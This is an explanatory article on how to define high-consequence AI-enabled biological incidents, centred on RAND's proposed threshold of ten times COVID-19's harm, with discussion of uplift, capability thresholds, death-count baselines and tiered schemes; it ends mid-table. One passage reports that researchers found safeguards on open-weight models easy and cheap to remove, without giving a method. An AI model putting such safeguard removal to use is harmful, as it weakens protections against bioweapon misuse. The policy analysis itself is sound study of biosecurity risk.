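# Defining high-consequence AI-enabled biological incidents: the ten-times-COVID threshold

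## The terms in the definition

A high-consequence AI-enabled biological incident is an outbreak, accident or attack involving a disease-causing organism or a toxin. An artificial intelligence (AI) system must have made the harm possible, more likely or worse, and the harm must be large enough to need its own planning. There is no agreed minimum for that harm. Under one proposal, the ten-times-COVID threshold, an event is high-consequence only if it does at least ten times as much harm as the COVID-19 pandemic did. The terms in this rule come from public health, biosecurity and AI policy, which sometimes use the same words differently.

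The phrase has become common because AI systems have become good at biology. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, cites an April 2026 test in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken the same practical virology exam. Causing an outbreak takes much more than a high exam score, and people disagree about how much more. These discussions are less productive when people have different events in mind.

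### From a poisoning to a pandemic

Biological events vary enormously in size. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States, infected seventeen more and cost billions of dollars to clean up. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least sixty-four people in the surrounding city. COVID-19 has caused at least 7 million reported deaths, more than a million times the toll of the letters. All three death tolls come from Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.

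Most of that gap is due to transmissibility, meaning whether one infected person can infect another. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so a release harms almost only those the spores reach. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, call such agents "self-limited", though they acknowledge that these agents can still harm large groups. With a transmissible agent, if each patient infects two others, the tenth round of infection has about a thousand new cases and the twentieth about a million. By then the size of the original release hardly matters. Severe containment measures then cause further harm.

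An agent that cannot spread between people would have trouble causing ten times as many deaths from infection as COVID-19, but a transmissible agent may still kill very few people. In 2004, a SARS outbreak began with two researchers at a Beijing virology institute. An emergency public health response followed, and no SARS cases have been reported anywhere in the world since that year.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

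*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event, such as a near miss, that could plausibly lead to such harm.

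If a chatbot gives a laboratory technician bad advice about storing a dangerous sample, the advice is a hazard. If the technician follows it and the container leaks inside a sealed cabinet, infecting nobody, the event is a near miss, but if the technician falls ill, it is an incident.

Perset and Aranda define two grades of severity above the plain incident. A serious AI incident involves at least one death, serious harm to health, or comparable damage of other kinds. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. The definition of a disaster sets no numerical threshold, and a disaster can be local. A failure that overwhelms one town would therefore fall into the same category as a pandemic ten times worse than COVID-19. This is adequate for incident reporting but not much help to someone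 planning for such a pandemic.

In biosafety, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2022) defines an accident as an unintended occurrence that *could* result in harm, so a WHO accident may be an OECD hazard. Reporting systems also differ on this point by design. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews the literature and examines nine cases from safety-critical industries, treats the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of seven choices that builders of a reporting system must make.

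No AI-enabled event has come close to the ten-times-COVID threshold, so in the strict sense the definition covers no events so far. Everything policymakers can observe today, from worrying test results to laboratory mishaps, is at most a hazard or a much smaller incident.

### Natural, accidental and deliberate origin

Biosecurity writers usually classify events by origin, as natural, accidental or deliberate. Ebola outbreaks that start when the virus crosses from animals to people are natural, the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak was accidental, and the anthrax letters were deliberate. WHO's term "biorisk" covers all three, since outbreaks strain hospitals in much the same way whatever their origin. Sometimes the origin is unknown, and scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 began with an animal or with a research-related accident. This doesn't affect its use as a yardstick, because the threshold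 measures harm regardless of cause.

An AI-enabled incident need not be deliberate, though readers often assume it is. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises that the research organisation RAND ran with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic. Even a natural outbreak could in principle qualify if an AI system made it worse, though few people who use the term "AI-enabled" seem to have that in mind.

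### AI-enabled events and uplift

"AI-enabled" describes an event. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contrasts AI-enhanced threats with "AI-agnostic" ones and points out that pathogens and toxins can already do harm without AI. The anthrax letters are an example of an AI-agnostic threat.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues define uplift as the difference between what someone could achieve with an AI system and what the same person could achieve without it, using textbooks, internet searches and existing expertise. A model that repeats facts from a public encyclopaedia gives little uplift, even if those facts are alarming. Pannu and colleagues use the word to mean helping novices with complex research tasks. The Belfer Center's definition is broader and also covers trained researchers who gain new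 techniques.

Measured uplift depends heavily on the task and the age of the model. A RAND study published in 2024 had teams plan hypothetical attacks with or without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. In a 2026 evaluation using computer-based biology tasks, such as multiple-choice questions and coding problems, novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, who report both results, consider the RAND result dated because today's models are far more capable. But the 2026 evaluation did not test hands-on laboratory skill, which remains a serious barrier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable of more than fifty experts, lists further reasons why uplift is hard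 to measure: biological data are uncertain, results vary with the setting, and much laboratory knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing.

The literature also distinguishes two kinds of uplift: lowering barriers and raising the ceiling. A general chatbot that helps a beginner understand a technical subject lowers a barrier, while a specialised design tool that lets an expert team attempt something they could not do before raises the ceiling. Lowering barriers mainly makes a harmful event more likely, because more people could cause one, whereas raising the ceiling mainly makes the worst event worse. A threshold of ten times COVID-19 is bound to draw attention to the ceiling, but it would also matter if more people had access to an agent that could already cause a vast pandemic.

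Whether a particular event was AI-enabled is a separate question. A person may receive substantial uplift and never harm anyone, and after an outbreak investigators would still have to determine whether the AI system made a difference.

### Reported deaths and excess deaths

A threshold set as a multiple of COVID-19's death toll depends on how those deaths are counted, and there are two common methods. Reported deaths are those that health authorities recorded as due to the disease, so they miss, for example, people who died of it at home without a test. Excess deaths are deaths from all causes over a period minus the number statisticians would have expected without the pandemic, so this method doesn't require knowing the cause of each death.

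Suppose a country expects 100,000 deaths in a year and has 112,000, of which doctors attribute 8,000 to the virus. Those 8,000 are the reported deaths, while excess deaths are 12,000. The difference of 4,000 consists of deaths from undiagnosed infections and indirect deaths, such as those of cancer patients whose treatment stopped, minus any deaths the pandemic prevented, for example by keeping drivers off the roads. For COVID-19, worldwide excess deaths are well above the reported 7 million. Setting a threshold at ten times the COVID-19 toll also multiplies the gap between the two counts by ten.

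Deaths are also the easiest harm to count. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short companion to Perset and Aranda's paper, notes that financial loss is quantifiable too, but psychological and reputational harm are much harder to quantify.

### Harm thresholds and capability thresholds

A harm threshold is a cut-off defined by outcomes. The OECD's threshold for a "serious incident" is a single death, while ten times COVID-19 is far higher.

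A capability threshold is a cut-off in what an AI model can do or help someone do. In October 2023 the White House issued an executive order on AI that singled out models capable of substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody has to die for a model to meet that description. (The same order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 computing operations, which is a cut-off in resources and serves only as a stand-in for capability. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025.)

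The AI company Anthropic uses its own capability thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that in June 2026 Anthropic judged that its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

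CB-1 is a capability threshold that includes a harm threshold. To apply it, an evaluator has to interpret "catastrophic", so two evaluators who agree entirely about a model's abilities could still disagree about whether it meets the threshold. The vagueness of "high-consequence" therefore affects rules that look purely technical.

### "High-consequence" without a number

Most authors who use the term "high-consequence" give no figure. Pannu and colleagues, a group based mainly at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, use it to mean large-scale harm to the public, such as an outbreak of transmissible disease that could grow into a pandemic. They argue that testing an AI model for every biological accident or misdeed it might contribute to, however small, would be a huge job, so evaluators should begin with the capabilities that could lead to the worst outcomes. They recommend testing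 for capabilities instead of working through a list of named pathogens, because such lists go out of date and can create false confidence. They concede that starting with the worst outcomes departs from traditional biosafety, which focuses more on common, smaller risks.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) described the range more fully in the preprint of that article, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. It includes new human pandemics, their equivalents in animals and plants, and other widespread environmental harm, all "regardless of human intent". A crop disease that ruined harvests on several continents would count, even if the direct human death toll were small. Their threshold is also much lower than ten times COVID-19, since an ordinary pandemic would meet it.

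The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, comes closer to giving a measure. NTI's *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, a 2025 statement whose signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the geneticist George Church, describes a sophisticated attacker who uses AI tools to produce an agent more dangerous than those found in nature. The signatories write that its release could cause a high-consequence event "as damaging as the COVID-19 pandemic or potentially much worse". This sentence describes an especially damaging scenario, and the signatories may well regard smaller events as high-consequence too. If it were read as a definition, it would set the minimum at one COVID-19, with no upper limit. NTI (2025), which reports on an exercise with the Munich Security Conference, refers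 to shared vulnerabilities to high-consequence biological events without comparing them to anything.

British public health uses a similar phrase with a different meaning. The UK government's guidance on *High consequence infectious diseases (HCID)* applies the label to diseases, such as Ebola and pneumonic plague, that typically kill a high proportion of patients, are hard to detect quickly, may lack effective treatment and need a special response. The criteria do not include the total number of deaths. COVID-19, the baseline for the ten-times-COVID threshold, is no longer classed as an HCID. It was added to the list in January 2020 and removed on 19 March 2020, during the pandemic, partly because its overall mortality rate had turned out to be low.

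### What a numerical cut-off is for

Batalis argues that no framework clearly defines which biological outcomes are concerning, and that without one officials struggle to rank threats or to design and test safeguards. A numerical threshold would give them a starting point. For example, an agency that can fund only one programme could ask which proposal would do the most against events above the threshold.

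Planners also have to choose scenarios. For the Belfer Center's report, experts submitted more than forty reasonable worst cases in January 2026, and the organisers merged these into a shortlist. The experts then assessed each shortlisted case for its probability by 2030 and its human, economic, environmental, political and geopolitical impact. The human impact ranged from assassinations with tens of casualties to pandemics affecting civilisation as a whole. Because there was no single cut-off, a toxin attack that kills few people but causes lasting panic could still be considered. A high cut-off on deaths would have excluded it and left a shorter list of more similar events.

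Forecasting is the most obvious use that needs a numerical threshold. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe this decade, meaning one that kills a hundred million people, and another gives 10 per cent, meaning one that kills a hundred thousand. They may not disagree, but until both give probabilities for the same event, nobody can average their answers or check them against what happens.

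Cut-offs can also trigger safeguards. Participants in the workshop behind RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* recommended "if–then" thresholds, under which a mitigation agreed in advance takes effect when a measurable indicator of hazard passes a set point, even if nobody can calculate the full risk. A death toll can define the outcome the safeguard should prevent, but the trigger has to be an indicator that people can measure before the harm occurs.

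## The ten-times-COVID threshold and the arguments for it

### Who uses the figure

The multiple of ten comes from a team at RAND. In August 2026 RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Its lead author, the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, runs RAND's research on AI and biotechnology. Two months later she discussed the work in a RAND podcast episode, *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). The host, Deanna Lee, said the report had focused on worst-case scenarios, "events at least 10 times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic". Guerra also spoke of "something that is at the scale of 10 times the COVID-19 pandemic".

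The two phrases differ slightly. Lee's sets a minimum, while Guerra's is looser and could cover an event eight times as bad. Neither gives a unit, and "scale" could mean deaths, infections or money. But Guerra's examples are all measured in deaths. She puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million and compares them with the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in less than two years, the Black Death (50 to 200 million) and smallpox (300 to 500 million in the twentieth century). The threshold therefore most naturally means ten times the confirmed deaths worldwide, or about 70 million. The lower estimate for 1918 falls short of that, and smallpox took most of a century to reach its total, so it qualifies only if the definition has no time limit.

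Elsewhere, RAND describes the same strategy without specifying a multiple of COVID-19's harm. RAND's announcement of the report (2026) refers to a "high-consequence AI-enabled biological attack". The summary reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* mentions high-consequence attacks with enhanced or novel pathogens, also without a figure. In an October interview, RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra said the strategy would prevent a "pandemic-scale biological attack". A second COVID-19 would be pandemic-scale but would do only a tenth of the harm that Lee's wording requires. These descriptions also mention only attacks, whereas Guerra also worries in the podcast about accidental laboratory leaks.

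RAND and a partner organisation, Helena, also held two workshops on AI-enabled biological threats that year. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the January meeting, where 22 participants, including AI researchers and ethicists, worked in small teams on ways to reduce the risk. In May, 15 policy specialists turned the results into implementation plans, which RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* covers. RAND's descriptions of the two meetings give no minimum size for the threats. The participants may not have needed one, since people can decide who should pay for a safeguard without agreeing on how many deaths it is meant to prevent.

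Outside RAND, comparisons with COVID-19 tend to be open-ended. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, warned of biological catastrophes well beyond COVID-19 in destructiveness. "Well beyond" could mean three times or a hundred times, which hardly matters in a paper meant to give policymakers a broad understanding of the subject but is too vague for forecasting. NTI's "potentially much worse" is also too vague for that purpose. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write of "potentially catastrophic risks" to the United States and its allies, and their strategy covers natural, accidental and deliberate incidents together.

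The ten-times-COVID threshold is therefore best read as the scope one team set for one study. Using it as a general definition of a high-consequence biological event requires a separate justification.

### What the number does in RAND's strategy

RAND's strategy layers nine mitigations so that someone who gets past one meets another. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. One expands screening of products and customers. Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, rapid outbreak response and attribution (identifying who was responsible). The remaining two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

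Guerra and her co-authors looked at what different kinds of attacker could do at each stage before an attack, and which obstacles would slow them down. A lone individual may give up when materials or information are out of reach. A state programme can often get round such controls, so RAND relies more on raising its costs and its chances of getting caught. Guerra's team had also tested open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify, and found it easy and cheap to remove their safeguards. She stresses that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack, but the result is still a good reason not to depend on any single layer of defence.

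Hardly any of this depends on the number ten. Customer screening works the same way whether the outbreak it prevents would have killed 7 million people or 70 million, and a faster outbreak response would have saved lives during COVID-19. The number matters more for measures with serious downsides. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that restricting public biological data, for example, could slow scientific progress. A government might accept that slowdown to prevent a catastrophe ten times worse than COVID-19, but not to prevent a much smaller one.

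Guerra also told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but she was talking about capability thresholds, not a level of harm such as ten times COVID-19.

### The argument from precedent

When Lee asked what a worst case might look like, Guerra replied that pandemics have already killed people on this scale, so planners are not dealing with fiction. She added that AI could help more people gain the expertise needed to cause such a pandemic, by accident or on purpose, and concluded that natural pandemics are no longer the only concern.

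Her historical examples show that an infectious disease can do this much damage, but those diseases arose naturally, so they are no evidence that a person with an AI system could produce the same result. It is also hard to tell from them how much damage a similar disease would do today. In 1918 doctors had no influenza vaccine and no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed influenza. But the world now has more than four times as many people, and they travel much faster. The examples can justify planners considering an event of this size, but they don't establish how likely it is.

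It also gives no reason to prefer ten to five or twenty, and neither does Guerra's answer, so a defender of the threshold would have to supply one. The following arguments are reconstructions of what a defender could say, and published work supports some of their premises.

### A yardstick people remember

One argument for defining the threshold as a multiple of COVID-19 is that officials may understand it more easily than a bare number. Nearly all of them lived through the pandemic, but few have a feel for the difference between 20 million deaths and 70 million.

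COVID-19 also moved people to act. Guerra had been in a federal government job for about six months when it began, and she says it led her to move into biosecurity. CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says that two years earlier, the US system for governing biosecurity had a clear direction and momentum because policymakers were responding to the pandemic and its lessons.

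But a remembered event can also distort judgement. People tend to stay too close to the starting point they are given, which psychologists call "anchoring". Someone who starts from COVID-19 will probably imagine the same disease with a larger death toll: mostly older victims, months of working from home, and a vaccine within a year. An event ten times as deadly might mainly kill young adults, or spread too fast for any vaccine to help, and planners who had only scaled up their memories of COVID-19 would have prepared for a different disease.

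People also experienced the pandemic differently, so "ten times COVID-19" means something different to someone who lost a parent in the first wave than to someone who spent 2020 in a country with closed borders and few cases. By the 2040s, some of the officials using the definition will have been small children during the pandemic.

Planners could avoid part of this problem by setting the minimum as an absolute number of deaths and using the comparison only to explain that this is about ten times the toll of COVID-19. The definition would stay fixed even as memories faded and historians revised their estimates. People would still tend to picture a larger COVID-19, so planners would need some scenarios that look nothing like it.

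### Where institutions might fail

A more ambitious defence of the threshold treats it as an estimate of the level of harm at which basic services would fail. During the pandemic, some hospitals ran out of beds and oxygen, but most governments continued to function, power stations ran and shops generally had food. A plan for a similar event can assume that these services will continue. At some higher level of harm they would not, because too many of the people who run them would be ill, dead, looking after relatives or afraid to come to work. If that level is near ten times COVID-19, events above it need a different kind of plan, one for keeping basic services running.

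An earlier RAND study supports part of this. It argues that preparing for every biological scenario, "no matter how severe", requires practical strategies to sustain critical functions at scale. That is a reason to plan for the failure of essential services, but it does not show that they would start to fail at ten times COVID-19. RAND's account of its work with NTI on governing AI in biology also says that scientists and policymakers lack a comprehensive understanding of the "ceiling of harm" that frontier AI models might enable. Without that understanding, it is difficult to say whether ten times COVID-19 is near the top of the range of possible harm or far below it.

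People may have chosen ten simply because they count in tens, and eight or fifteen would be just as easy to defend. Guerra's example of the 1918 influenza weakens the case that ten marks a breaking point. That pandemic killed roughly as many people as ten COVID-19 pandemics, in a world with less than a quarter of today's population. Most states survived it, even though many had just fought a world war. Modern societies may be more fragile because they depend on long supply chains and keep little in stock, but that claim needs evidence.

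Deaths are also an unreliable guide to breakdown. A disease that killed 70 million people over five years, most of them over eighty, would meet the threshold. One that killed 20 million in three months, most of them of working age, would fall below it but would probably leave more hospitals and power stations without staff.

A more modest defence is that ten could simply stand for an order of magnitude. Many countries set the voting age at eighteen because they need a line and a simple one is easier to apply, though nobody thinks people gain judgement on that birthday. Readers would also be less likely to mistake a round number for a measurement. This defence is fair, but it limits how the threshold can be used. If ten is only approximate, a scenario estimated at eight times COVID-19 deserves much the same planning as one estimated at eleven, and it would make little sense to drop the smaller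 one from a list for falling below ten.

### Separating pandemics from local attacks

Local attacks and pandemics call for different preparations. After a local attack, police look for the attacker, specialist teams clean the site, and neighbouring regions can send help. In a severe pandemic, every region needs help at once. A minimum of ten times COVID-19 would certainly distinguish local attacks from pandemics.

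A much lower threshold would also separate pandemics from local attacks, however. A minimum of one million deaths would exclude the anthrax letters and similar attacks by a wide margin. The need for this separation is a reason to have some minimum, but it doesn't help choose between one million deaths and 70 million.

A definition of high-consequence incidents may not require a count of deaths. Like Pannu and colleagues, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sets priorities by type of event and puts possible pandemics first, though it adds that other harms need governing too. But pandemics vary widely in severity, and many people barely remember the 2009 influenza pandemic. A death toll is useful as a second condition to exclude the mild ones.

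### Scarce effort and the likelier small attack

Biosecurity has limited money and few specialists, so a defender of the threshold could argue that these resources should go where they prevent the most harm. This argument depends on harm being heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a one-in-ten chance of an attack that kills 100 people and a one-in-100,000 chance of an event that kills 70 million. The first averages 10 deaths a year and the second averages 700, so the larger event deserves more attention even though it is ten thousand times less likely. But if the chance of the larger event is really one in ten million, its average drops to 7 deaths a year, slightly below that of the small attack. The case for concentrating on the worst events therefore depends on a probability that nobody can estimate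 well enough to tell one in 100,000 from one in ten million.

The few biological attacks so far have been small. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that such attacks remain extremely rare, even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. It quotes Batalis as saying that people with the skills to carry out an attack don't necessarily want to.

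Participants in the CGSR workshop found no good explanation for why biological attacks are so rare, since the technical barriers seemed low to them and deterrence seemed weak. Attackers may prefer explosives or chemicals, or the taboo against biological weapons may be stronger than people often assume. An AI system that supplies skill is dangerous if a lack of skill has been holding attackers back, but it may change much less if the taboo has been stopping them, though Guerra counts motivation among the barriers that AI might lower.

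NTI concluded from its 2025 exercise that AI is both lowering the barriers to biological attacks and increasing the maximum harm they could cause. Lower barriers would make small attacks more likely as well as large ones, so even a steep rise in AI-enabled risk might not be concentrated above the threshold.

In Deccan Herald's *Artificial intelligence may save us or may construct viruses to kill us*, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, says that a pathogen able to kill hundreds of millions of people would cost no more to create than one able to kill hundreds of thousands. If he is right, cost will not keep attacks small, which is a reason to doubt that larger attacks must be much rarer. But he is comparing two enormous events, and even the smaller one would kill far more people than the anthrax letters did. His comparison also leaves out motive. Many attackers want to hurt a particular enemy,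 and a pandemic would reach their own side too.

In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher raises a different worry about priorities. He thinks that predictions of a civilisation-ending virus and confident dismissals of any AI risk are drawing attention away from a "less flashy middle path", which bases defence on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. The criticism applies only partly to RAND, because ten times COVID-19 is far short of the end of civilisation and RAND's nine measures include rapid outbreak response. It would apply fully to an agency that used the threshold to justify cutting its work on ordinary influenza.

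The objection that small attacks are more likely is weaker when one measure helps against outbreaks of many sizes. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a national monitoring system that includes testing wastewater for signs of disease. Such a system could detect an outbreak before anyone knew how large it would become. The Belfer Center warns elsewhere that public health systems often identify threats only after they have begun to spread, which is a weakness in both moderate and extreme pandemics. Planners have to choose between preparing for large and small events mainly when a measure is useful for only one of them, such as an emergency plan for running a power grid with half its staff.

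### A second COVID-19 below the line

Under the ten-times-COVID threshold, neither a repeat of COVID-19 nor a pandemic five times as bad, with about 35 million confirmed deaths, would count as a high-consequence biological event. Most people would find this strange, and it could have practical effects. A minister with a tight budget might read "below the threshold" as "tolerable". A company might report that its AI model posed no high-consequence risk when it meant only that the model was unlikely to contribute to anything ten times as bad as COVID-19.

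Defenders can reply that the threshold only marks the scope of a piece of work. Designing a dam to withstand the worst flood in a thousand years doesn't imply that smaller floods are acceptable, and the dam will hold those back too. The comparison works for measures such as early warning, which also help in smaller outbreaks. It fails if the threshold determines whether anyone acts at all, because a safeguard that starts only above the threshold gives no protection below it.

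People also use labels outside the studies that introduce them. RAND's announcement uses "high-consequence" with no number, and in the podcast Lee uses the number without that label. A reader who saw both could easily conclude that "high-consequence" means at least ten times COVID-19. Writers who adopt the figure can prevent this by using a narrower name for incidents of that size, such as "extreme pandemics", and keeping "high-consequence" for the wider class.

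### Several tiers in place of one line

Another solution is to use several tiers, each tied to what planners can assume about the event. Perset and Aranda already grade AI incidents by severity. For biological events, a simple scheme might look like this:

| Tier | Illustrative size | What planners assume |
|---|---|---|
| Local event | Little or no spread between people | Help can come from unaffected areas |
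| Severe pandemic | Roughly the harm of COVID-19, up to ten times as much | Everyone needs help at once, but essential services keep running |
| Extreme pandemic | At least ten times COVID-19 | Essential services may fail |

This scheme gives a second COVID-19 its own tier, so nobody can mistake it for an acceptable loss. Forecasters can give a separate probability for each tier, which would show whether they disagree about pandemics in general or only about the worst ones. The ten-times threshold then only marks where planning assumptions change, and planners can lower it if research shows that services would fail sooner.

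Tiers have drawbacks, including a second boundary to argue about and an upper one that is still a round number. An outbreak that has a smaller toll than COVID-19 but spreads across several countries falls between the first two rows, so the scheme would need another row or a broader definition of an existing one. Tiers also don't settle how a government should divide its money between them, and the top tier may still attract most of the attention because it is the most frightening.

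The tiers would be most useful before an event, for choosing scenarios and comparing plans. In the first weeks of an outbreak, nobody can know which tier it will reach, so health agencies would have to begin responding to severe and extreme pandemics in much the same way.

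## What ten times COVID-19 amounts to

The threshold depends on the baseline, meaning the estimate of COVID-19's harm that the rule multiplies by ten. Guerra's figure of about 7 million confirmed deaths gives a threshold of about 70 million. Estimates of the full death toll are roughly two and a half to four times as high, and the highest of the main ones gives a threshold of about 270 million.

### Counting the dead

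WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) gives 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths for 2020 to 2023 and 22.1 million excess deaths over the same period. For every reported death, there was nearly one additional excess death in 2020 and about nine by 2023. Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026) quotes WHO as explaining that strain on health care seems to have caused many indirect deaths in 2021, while the later rise in the ratio came increasingly from under-reporting, because many countries had stopped widespread testing.

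The total of 22.1 million is higher than the estimate in WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021* (2022) mostly because it covers two more years. The earlier estimate had a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. WHO's newer report estimates 10.4 million excess deaths in 2021 and a 6.2 per cent rise over expected deaths in 2020, or about 3.6 million, so the first two years still come to about 14 million. The other 8 million or so occurred in 2022 and 2023. A threshold of ten times "WHO's estimate", without dates, could therefore mean 149 million or 221 million deaths.

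The highest of the main estimates comes from The Economist. The newspaper could get figures for total deaths from only 84 of the 156 countries with at least a million people, so it built a machine-learning model to estimate the rest. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) uses the result, about 27 million excess deaths between January 2020 and November 2023. One published range for the true toll runs from 18.5 million to 35.2 million. Multiplied by ten, that range spans 167 million deaths, more than twice the threshold based on reported deaths.

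The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, first estimated 18.2 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021. IHME (2024) later lowered that estimate to nearly 16 million. This revision alone would have lowered a threshold of ten times IHME's estimate by more than 20 million deaths. A later paper from IHME's Global Burden of Disease Study, *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, estimates that COVID-19 killed 18.0 million people between 2020 and 2023. That count includes deaths from undiagnosed infections but not deaths the pandemic caused indirectly.

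| Count of COVID-19 deaths | Period | Estimate | Ten times | Share of 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths (WHO) | 2020–2023 | 7.0 million | 70 million | 0.8% |
| Excess deaths (WHO, 2022) | 2020–2021 | 14.9 million | 149 million | 1.8% |
| Deaths from COVID-19 itself (Global Burden of Disease Study) | 2020–2023 | 18.0 million | 180 million | 2.2% |
| Excess deaths (WHO, 2026) | 2020–2023 | 22.1 million | 221 million | 2.7% |
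| Excess deaths (The Economist) | January 2020–November 2023 | 27 million | 270 million | 3.3% |

The lowest cut-off is about one person in 120 and the highest about one in 30. In 2021, the worst year of the pandemic, 17.9 per cent more people died than WHO would have expected without the pandemic. Ten times that excess in a single year would mean 104 million additional deaths, bringing total deaths to nearly three times those of a normal year.

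Estimates of excess deaths are sensitive to how many deaths statisticians would have expected without the pandemic. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)* describes a method by Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak, who fit a statistical model to each country's deaths from 2015 to 2019 and project the trend forward. An older method averaged those five years, which sets expected deaths too low in a country with a growing and ageing population and so overstates excess deaths.

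Small differences of this kind matter because the rule multiplies them by ten. WHO's figures imply about 58 million expected deaths worldwide in 2021. A 1 per cent error in expected deaths changes the excess by about 580,000 deaths a year, or 2.3 million over four years. The threshold then moves by 23 million, about a third of its value when calculated from reported deaths.

Reported deaths avoid this problem because nobody has to model what would have happened without the pandemic. They are also available within days. But recording them depends on tests, doctors and registrars, all of which would be scarcer in a pandemic ten times worse than COVID-19. The actual toll could pass 200 million while the official count stayed below 70 million. Excess deaths are therefore the better measure of harm, but estimates take years to settle, and no international body can calculate them directly for countries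 that do not register most deaths.

### Infections, money and years of life

The multiple of ten cannot refer to the number of people infected. More than 70 per cent of the world's population had probably caught the virus by the end of 2022, and ten times that would be more than seven times the world's population. Counting repeat infections would make the multiple possible, but a mild virus that people caught every winter would then eventually reach it. Using confirmed cases would also be strange, because countries have reported about 779 million, and ten times that would require a positive test from nearly everyone alive.

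Ten times the economic loss is at least possible. A common estimate of the output the world lost to the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 is about 12 trillion dollars. Ten times that is 120 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. A loss of that size could be spread over time, with world output running about 10 per cent below its expected path for a decade, or 50 per cent below for two years.

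An economic threshold would catch events that a death toll misses, such as a crop disease. It also has the same weakness as excess deaths, because economists have to estimate what output would have been without the pandemic. And it depends heavily on the response. A government that closes shops and offices may lose output and save lives, so the better-managed of two outbreaks could look worse in dollars. Inflation and growth are a further nuisance, since a sum fixed in 2020 dollars gets easier to reach as the world economy expands. (Neither dollars nor deaths fully capture closed schools or failing services.)

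Statisticians calculate years of life lost by estimating how many more years each person who died would normally have lived, given their age, and adding up the results. COVID-19 ranks lower on this measure than on number of deaths because it killed mainly older people. In the Global Burden of Disease Study, the age group with the most COVID-19 deaths was 70 to 74 in 2020 and 2021, 80 to 84 in 2022, and 85 to 89 in 2023.

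Counting years of life lost instead of deaths can greatly reduce the number of deaths needed to reach the threshold. If people who died of COVID-19 lost 20 years of life on average and people who died of a new disease lost 50, the new disease would reach ten times COVID-19 with only four times as many deaths. That is 28 million deaths on the reported baseline, less than half of the 70 million required when counting deaths alone. Both averages are illustrative, but a disease that mainly kills children or young adults would need fewer deaths to reach the threshold.

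This measure has several drawbacks. It gives the death of an eighty-year-old less weight than the death of a thirty-year-old, which many people reject on principle. It also tends to overstate the loss from COVID-19 if statisticians use ordinary life expectancies, because, as Our World in Data notes, some victims might have died of another cause soon afterwards. WHO estimates that 61 million people died worldwide in 2023 and has meaningful information on the cause of death for only about a fifth of them, so researchers would have to model both the number of victims and their ages for much of the world.

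### Four events against the threshold

The table compares two fictional and two real pandemics with COVID-19 to show how much the choice of baseline matters. Each multiple is the event's death toll divided by one of the estimates of COVID-19 deaths, so a multiple of 10 or more meets the threshold.

| Event | Deaths | Reported (7.0 million) | COVID-19 itself (18.0 million) | WHO excess (22.1 million) | The Economist excess (27 million) |
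|---|---|---|---|---|---|
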